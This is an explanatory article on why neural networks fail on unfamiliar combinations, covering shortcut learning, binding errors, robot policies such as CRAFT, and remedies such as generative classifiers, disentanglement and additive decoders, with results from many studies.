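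In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The robot model π0.7 was much better than earlier models at following an instruction to do the reverse. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite direction, but this depended on a second network that generated images of the next goal. That network had learned from web images, so the new combination didn't have to come from the robot policy alone.

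π0.7 succeeded on roughly 60% to 80% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. One test involved folding a shirt with a type of robot that had no laundry recordings in the training data. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time (80.6%). It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single overall instruction, but it could when a person supplied the steps one at a time. The researchers then used such coaching to train a high-level policy that supplied the steps by itself, and the robot did about as well without a person. These results show that π0.7 can follow familiar kinds of instruction in a new order, but the order originally came from people.

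To test whether variety mattered, Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks. Performance on new tasks fell substantially, but it fell much less when they removed a random fifth instead. Both cuts left the same amount of data, so the difference supports the view that varied combinations help. However, the researchers say they can't be certain which tasks are new, because related actions may appear elsewhere in the data under different labels.

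*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* provides better-controlled evidence on a much smaller scale, using a simulated robot. The robot's success on commands it had not been trained on fell from 85.1% to 29% as its vocabulary shrank. Its success on the training commands stayed high, so the decline was specific to new combinations. Each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands with the largest vocabulary and four with the smallest.

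The same robots first learned the training commands by rote and generalised later. Halfway through training, their internal codes for verbs were only partly consistent across colours, but by the end they followed the same pattern for every colour. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of ten robots began to get these commands right, then got worse, and later improved again. The temporary decline is consistent with a general rule replacing memorised answers for a time.

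### Binding errors and rare pairings

Vision-language models also have difficulty working out which colour belongs to which shape when an image contains several objects. This is known as the *binding problem*. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of mistaking a red circle and a blue square for a blue circle and a red square.

This mistake can happen even with perfectly composable features. If a model represents a scene only by adding up the vectors for its colours and shapes, then

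(red + circle) + (blue + square) = (blue + circle) + (red + square).

The model needs more information, such as each feature's position, to tell the two scenes apart. Poor binding alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures binding with 9,580 questions about groups of similar objects, such as what colour the middle car in a row is. Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 80.13% of the questions correctly and gave the answer for another object in the group on 5.79%. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.52% correctly and made this error on 9.31%. For five smaller open models, some several years old, the rate of this error ranged from 13.65% to 34.01%.

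Between 77% and 85% of these mix-ups involved a neighbouring object, but random mix-ups would do so about 60% of the time because most groups had only three objects. The images are also of ordinary things, so the test doesn't show whether models have more trouble with combinations missing from training.

Tests of image generators address that question more directly. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) compared 113 rare pairs of concepts with common counterparts. The generators did well on the common pairs but consistently worse on the rare ones. *RADIANCE* (2026) suggests that the familiar version of an object suppresses the unusual property. For example, a model that can draw both dolphins and thorns may omit the thorns when asked for a thorny dolphin. This resembles the blurred grid, where a network falls back on familiar pairings when the shape is unclear.

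Rare pairs may also be harder to draw for other reasons, and they may still have appeared in training. The comparison therefore shows that familiarity is associated with better results, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a shortcut.

Simple combinations are no longer a demanding test for image generators. GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts combine several objects and properties, was a common measure of this ability. *VisionDirector* (2025) reports a score of 0.94 out of 1 for a system that checks and revises its own pictures. *EPIC* (2026) calls the benchmark substantially saturated and finds that its automatic marking rejects some correct images.

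Harder prompts still cause many failures. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests nine abilities, including following instructions that contradict ordinary experience. On its strict measure, Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. Only the prompts had changed, so the image generator could already draw some things that it failed to produce from the original wording. These overall scores don't measure how well the generator combines properties, and the largest gains were in tasks that required reasoning or displaying text.

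### Language models and unfamiliar environments

The controlled tests described earlier give mixed results for language models. Models do worst when they have to combine the steps internally instead of writing them out, which many tasks don't require.

Large language models also have more varied training data than robots. A common word appears in a vast range of sentences, whereas an object in a robot dataset may appear with only one or two destinations. This would explain why robots still rely on such simple shortcuts, although no experiment described here compares the two kinds of model on the same combinations.

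ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more broadly, by placing a model in small interactive environments whose rules it must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), in "ARC-AGI-3", reported that people could solve every environment but leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

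These scores rule out the general claim that trained networks can't handle novelty. They don't show that the model has composable features, because it can also succeed by trying actions, observing the results and correcting wrong guesses. The gap between the two setups is further evidence that success depends on more than the network's features. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't control which combinations a model encountered in training, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model used a reusable feature or a familiar pattern that happened to work.

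## What the remedies reveal about the cause

Each account of why networks fail on new combinations also predicts what should help, so attempts to fix the problem can serve as experiments:

| Account | Should help | Should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Networks settle for the easiest cue | Examples where that cue is wrong, or a loss that keeps teaching the other cues | More examples where the cues agree |
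| Undivided networks mix reusable and memorised features | Separate modules for the two kinds of feature | Balancing the data |
| Composable features are not enough | Limits on how later layers combine the features | Cleaner features |
| Varied combinations make features composable | New combinations that link the others | More images of the same combinations |

A remedy can work without removing the cause, so its success alone is weak evidence of what the cause is. Studies that remove parts of a remedy one at a time are more informative.

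### Same scene, different instruction

In the cube-and-plate test by Yang and colleagues, robots learned to put each cube on the plate of the same colour and then mostly failed on other colour combinations. Their remedy, CRAFT, is based on *counterfactual pairs*, which keep the camera image from a recording but change the instruction to a combination that nobody demonstrated. For example, the image shows the robot holding the yellow cube, but the instruction now names the green plate, so the robot can no longer infer the task from the image alone.

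No recording shows the right movement for such a pair. Some recordings do show a robot placing a cube on the green plate, but the arm starts from a different position, so the policy can't simply copy the movement. CRAFT therefore divides the policy's internal code into a skill part, which depends on the image and the instruction, and a state part, which depends only on the image. Training then has three steps:

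1. The policy computes a skill code for the yellow cube and the changed instruction.
2. CRAFT combines this code with the state code from a recording in which the robot really does place a cube on the green plate.
3. The policy predicts the movement in that recording, and the error corrects the skill code.

Other pairs change only a later step. Naming a different plate in the instruction should not affect how the robot reaches for the yellow cube, so the recorded movement remains correct during that reach.

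These are the success rates on new combinations. The three-step task adds pressing a coloured button:

| Model | Two steps, standard | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, standard | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

On a real arm, π0.5 went from 9 successes in 60 trials to 43, and still succeeded in 19 of 20 familiar trials.

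CRAFT also trains the skill codes to be interchangeable between recordings of the same skill. This training alone gave success rates on new pairs of 0.3% for π0.5 and 6.1% for GR00T. Reusable codes were therefore not enough, because the policy also had to learn which code to use for a new instruction. Adding pairs that change the current step raised success to 14.7% and 12.1%, while adding only pairs that change a later step did not help. Adding both kinds raised success to 84.2% and 72.1%.

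The simplest version of the shortcut account doesn't predict this jump, because pairs that change the current step already break the link between image and task and so should have provided most of the benefit. The other pairs teach the policy to ignore the parts of the instruction that don't matter yet. Together, the two kinds of pairs train something close to a composable feature, one that varies only with its own factor.

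*When Vision Overrides Language* presents a method that only strengthens the influence of the instruction. It raised π0.5 to 66.5%, but π0 to just 6.8% and GR00T to 4.9%. This fits the earlier evidence that π0.5 has a usable feature but a shortcut overrides it, while π0 may lack the feature.

In the two-step task, CRAFT's changed instructions come from the same twelve combinations as the test. The policy has therefore already processed the wording of these "undemonstrated" combinations, though never the matching movements. CRAFT also needs labels for the skill in progress at each moment, which a vision-language model supplies, and it assumes a fixed order of steps.

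### Why one exception outweighs many ordinary examples

The earlier example with a strong colour cue and a weak shape cue shows why conflicting items are so valuable. With weights of 3 for colour and 1 for shape, an ordinary item has a margin of 10 and a pull on the weights of about 0.00005. A conflicting item has a margin of −8 and a pull of almost 1, so it counts for as much as about 22,000 ordinary items. Its pull is also in a more useful direction, because it reduces the colour weight and increases the shape weight, whereas ordinary items increase both.

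The same is true without gradient descent. Suppose a colour rule and a shape rule seem equally plausible, and either would be right 95% of the time. An example on which they agree is equally likely under both, so even a million such examples leave the odds at 1 to 1, while one example on which they disagree changes the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of whichever rule was right.

A network may still memorise a single exception to a shortcut, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. Exceptions work better when they are too varied to memorise, and CRAFT can produce such exceptions from many moments in every recording.

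New combinations also help against memorisation, but here they help because they link the cells of the grid. When training pairs each colour with only one shape, adding red circles and green triangles to the three trained cells lets additive codes determine the other four. Adding more red squares could not do this, however many were added.

### Mixing real and synthetic recordings

Researchers can change the scene instead of the instruction. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 200 real robot recordings. An image editor changed the background or lighting in the first frame of each recording, and a video generator then redrew the whole recording in that style from every camera angle. The generator followed the outlines in the original video, so the recorded movements still matched the new one.

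They trained policies on real recordings alone or on a mixture, and ran 20 trials in each condition:

| Task and policy | Familiar scene | New lighting | Extra objects | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a toy, π0 | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| Folding clothes, π0 | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
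| Picking up a toy, Diffusion Policy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

Success rose most with new backgrounds and textures, as expected if the original policies relied on the look of the scene. It also rose in familiar scenes, where that shortcut still works, so the synthetic recordings must also have helped in some other way. Because the tests used new surroundings but not new combinations of skills, they support the idea that policies relied on the wrong factor and give little evidence about whether policies memorised combinations.

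More synthetic data wasn't always better. Tong and colleagues also measured how far a policy's predicted movements were from the real ones in unfamiliar scenes. The error was 0.0700 without synthetic recordings and 0.0010 with equal numbers of real and synthetic ones. It rose to 0.0242 with three synthetic recordings for each real one, then fell to 0.0015 with four. The researchers describe the three-to-one mixture as a transition at which training becomes unstable. Because the error fell again at four to one, the rise looks more like the result of one bad mixture, or one bad training run, than a general limit.

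### Modelling the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns how likely each label is given the image, whereas a *generative classifier* learns how likely the image is given each label. The generative classifier then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. If all labels are equally common, it chooses the one that makes the image most likely.

If all squares are red and all circles are blue, an ordinary classifier can rely on colour alone, but a generative classifier must also predict shape. If it has learned only colour and gives each shape a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) higher on every image than if it had learned shape, so training still pushes it to learn shape.

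That pressure does not guarantee that shape will affect the answer. The probability of an image splits into two parts:

p(colour, shape | label) = p(colour | label) × p(shape | colour, label).

In these data, colour predicts shape, so the model can learn the second part without using the label. That part is then the same for every label and cancels out when the labels are compared, so the model classifies by colour alone. A few blue squares in training would change this, because the label would then predict shape better than colour does.

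In their experiments, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained all their models from scratch and selected them without any information about the shortcut. The harder test below is the worst group of examples, images from a new source, or both:

| Dataset | Harder test, ordinary | Harder test, generative | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative |
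|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The researchers also measured the training signal directly on CivilComments. The gradient from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, but rose slightly during training in the generative one. This difference is good evidence for the mechanism behind gradient starvation.

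Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They trained a transformer to predict all the words of a comment and then its label, so that, like the generative classifier, it had to model the whole input. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same architecture trained to predict only the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. Learning every feature was therefore not enough. The generative classifier did better because it learned how each feature depends on the label. The starvation account doesn't predict this if it treats the weaker feature as simply missing. The result fits better with the evidence from retraining the last layer, which showed that the feature was often present but unused.

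Generative classifiers have a preference of their own, for cues that vary little within a class. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, on an intended cue that averaged +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A spurious cue, of size B, matched the label 90% of the time. For independent cues, the method sets each weight to the gap between the two class averages divided by the variance within a class. When the intended cue's standard deviation is 0.15, it contributes 2/0.15², or about 89, to a typical item's score. The spurious cue contributes

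(1.6B / 0.36B²) × B ≈ 4.4.

B cancels out, so making the spurious cue larger doesn't give it more influence, unlike in the worked example of starvation. But when the intended cue has a standard deviation of 0.6, its contribution drops to 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. In that setting, the generative method did worse than an ordinary classifier on both kinds of test.

Generative classifiers are also slow, because they must evaluate the input under every label, and the image versions need many passes per label. Li and colleagues say the method currently takes too much computation to be practical. Their benchmarks involve rare groups and new sources of data, so the results don't show whether the method would handle combinations absent from training.

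### Separating the disease from the shortcut

If entangled features cause the problem, forcing a network to separate them should help. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. The networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for the intended label and two for a known misleading factor. Most of the methods penalised the network when the two pairs were statistically related.

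In one task, the network looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In another, it looked for drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the misleading factor was an artificial filter. The third task used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the misleading factor. The hardest test reversed the link between the label and the misleading factor.

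The scores below give the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one on that test, so guessing would score 50. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for the diagnosis, ideally 50%.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Sex readable from diagnosis code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
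| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52% |

Rebalancing means repeating the rare combinations until they are as common as the others. Adding a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, gave the most consistent results, but on the X-rays the two together scored only one point higher than rebalancing alone, well within the variation between runs. The network trained with rebalancing alone still encoded the patient's sex in its diagnosis code but relied on it much less. Clean separation is therefore not always necessary, which suggests that the main problem on the X-rays was which feature the network used.

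The distance-correlation penalty probably needed rebalancing because the labels were correlated. If sex and diagnosis match in 95% of images, perfectly accurate codes for them must also be strongly correlated, so the penalty works against accuracy. Rebalancing removes this conflict. This explanation can't be complete, because it should also apply to the mutual-information penalty, which did well without rebalancing. The mutual-information method was much slower, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with 3 for the combined method.

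Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation. On the digits, the remedies brought no substantial gain until the misleading factor matched the label in more than 85% of training images. All of their methods except ordinary training require someone to know and label the misleading factor in advance.

### Penalising the strongest cue

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do without such labels. Their method, SITAR, uses a β-VAE to turn each image into a list of numbers that vary fairly independently. SITAR then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds noise to that number in proportion to the correlation. The classifier is trained to give the right answer despite the noise, and nearly the same answer with and without it.

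For small amounts of noise, this is provably roughly equivalent to adding a penalty for sensitivity to each number. The penalty grows with the square of the correlation, so a number with a correlation of 0.8 gets 16 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.2.

The method identifies shortcuts only by their strong correlation with the label, so it cannot distinguish them from good predictors. It works on coloured digits because colour is encoded in a single number that correlates strongly with the label (0.72), while the digit's shape is spread over several numbers with weaker correlations. If the intended cue were encoded in one number and the shortcut were spread over many, the penalty would fall mainly on the intended cue.

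The results fit this interpretation. When colour always matched the label in training, an ordinary network scored 0% on digits with the colours reversed, while SITAR scored 70.3%, close to the maximum of 75% for a network that uses only shape. On familiar colours, SITAR scored 70.8% and the ordinary network 100%, because SITAR no longer relied on colour, which predicted the label perfectly. When colour carried no information about the label, SITAR scored 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network.

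Pal and colleagues also trained on photographs without any of the conflicting combinations, such as blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% to 58.9% for hair colour, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% for birds, where the background is spread across the image and harder to isolate. They report that SITAR scored higher than generative classifiers on the standard bird dataset, but the comparison is uneven because SITAR used a pretrained network and the generative classifiers did not.

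SITAR needs disentangled features to find the shortcut and add noise there, not to give the network parts to recombine. With a more entangled code, accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%, and adding equal noise to every number didn't help either.

### Building in the rule of combination

The remedies with the strongest guarantees restrict what the network can compute. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study images of two simple shapes. In the simplest case, the image is a sum of two pictures, one for each shape:

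image(a, b) = picture₁(a) + picture₂(b).

If the training images pair every version of each shape with one standard version of the other, adding and subtracting those images gives the image of any new pair, as with additive codes.

The theorem also covers more complicated rules, such as one shape hiding part of another. The training data must then include each part of the hidden shape at least once, because the network cannot learn parts it never has to draw.

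One experiment compared a network with a separate part for each shape and an undivided network of about the same size. Both received the true properties of the shapes and drew familiar combinations well. Over all combinations, R² was 0.95 for the divided network and −0.50 for the undivided one, which was worse than always drawing the average image. When the two shapes always overlapped heavily in training, the divided network's score fell to 0.59, as the theory predicts. A version that handled transparency scored 0.98 even though it broke one of the theorem's conditions, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

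These results support the view that composable features are not enough, since the undivided network failed even with perfect factors. However, the guarantee holds only if the network matches the training data perfectly and the researchers know the rule of combination. Wiedemer and colleagues note that nobody knows this rule in advance for language.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, train networks without giving them the true factors. In one experiment, the training images showed two balls at various heights, but never both in the upper half. An additive decoder, which draws a separate picture for each ball and adds them together, could draw both balls high up, while an unrestricted decoder could not. The additive decoder's internal codes also matched the true heights more closely, scoring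 91.5 out of 100 compared with 70.6 for the unrestricted decoder. Restricting how the decoder combined features therefore improved disentanglement, although the effect is usually supposed to run the other way, from disentanglement to better recombination.

An additive decoder can't draw one ball in front of another, because it would add their brightness where they overlap. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed such images from the dataset where balls move in two dimensions. They also had to decide in advance which factors belong together, and they note that dividing the factors more finely gives a stronger guarantee but reduces the range of images the decoder can draw. Additivity likewise helped Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models on some tasks but made another, transitive equivalence, impossible.

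Other work has tried to extend these guarantees or relax their assumptions. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for networks that keep a separate code for each object. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls additive decoders restrictive and assumes instead that each factor adds a term to an image's *energy*, a score that is lower for more likely images. The image then no longer has to be a sum of separate images, one for each factor. The guarantee for the modular students of Schug and colleagues covers new tasks instead of new images, and it holds only if the students build their networks from modules in the same way as the teacher.

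A softer alternative is to encourage modules without building them in. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks form modules on modular tasks when noise grows with a unit's activity, and that they can still learn other tasks. Networks with modular early layers also did well far outside their training data. Without such help, a flexible network needed exponentially many examples to find a modular solution. This supports modular structure, but Redhardt and colleagues' dense networks succeeded on modular tasks with far fewer examples than there were combinations, so the difficulty must depend on the task. Modules also often fail to specialise on their own.

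### Practice at composing

Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, *meta-learning*, keeps the architecture and changes the curriculum. Word meanings change from one small task to the next, so a stored meaning for "jump" soon becomes useless. The network does better by learning how to infer word meanings from a few examples and combine them.

The method's success fits the view that memorised items blocked composition, because the method makes memorising them useless. It also counts against the claim that composition requires a modular architecture, since only the training changed.

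*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains the result by separating two levels of learning. Within a task, the network has to handle combinations missing from its examples. But it has practised many tasks of this kind during training, so the new task is familiar. The success can therefore count as evidence that varied training data helps, with the variety coming from tasks instead of combinations. This explanation would also account for the model's failure on commands that needed longer action sequences, which its practice tasks did not cover.

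*From Frege to chatGPT* allows for two responses. One is that people can compose in truly unfamiliar situations, so the network is a poor model of them. The other is that human composition may also depend on long practice, through evolution or experience.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) is more critical. It argues that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single network that had them would not. It finds that Lake and Baroni's model still fails on several examples and therefore does not meet this standard. Goodale and Mascarenhas reached a similar conclusion from their own tests.

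### What the successful remedies add

The remedies fall into two groups, depending on whether the training data contain any exceptions to the shortcut. When there are a few exceptions, as in the medical images, rebalancing can work by giving them more weight. Generative classifiers also did well on data with exceptions, because ordinary examples kept contributing to training. These successes support the starvation account, in which standard training makes poor use of information already in the data, because the data included what was needed to reject the shortcut.

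When the training data contains none of the conflicting combinations, several rules fit it equally well, and every successful remedy adds an assumption that favours one of them. CRAFT specifies which skill each instruction requires, SITAR assumes that the strongest cue is misleading, and additive decoders fix how the parts combine. Meta-learning adds its assumption through the choice of practice tasks. Each remedy can fail when its assumption is wrong, as SITAR would if colour were the intended cue.
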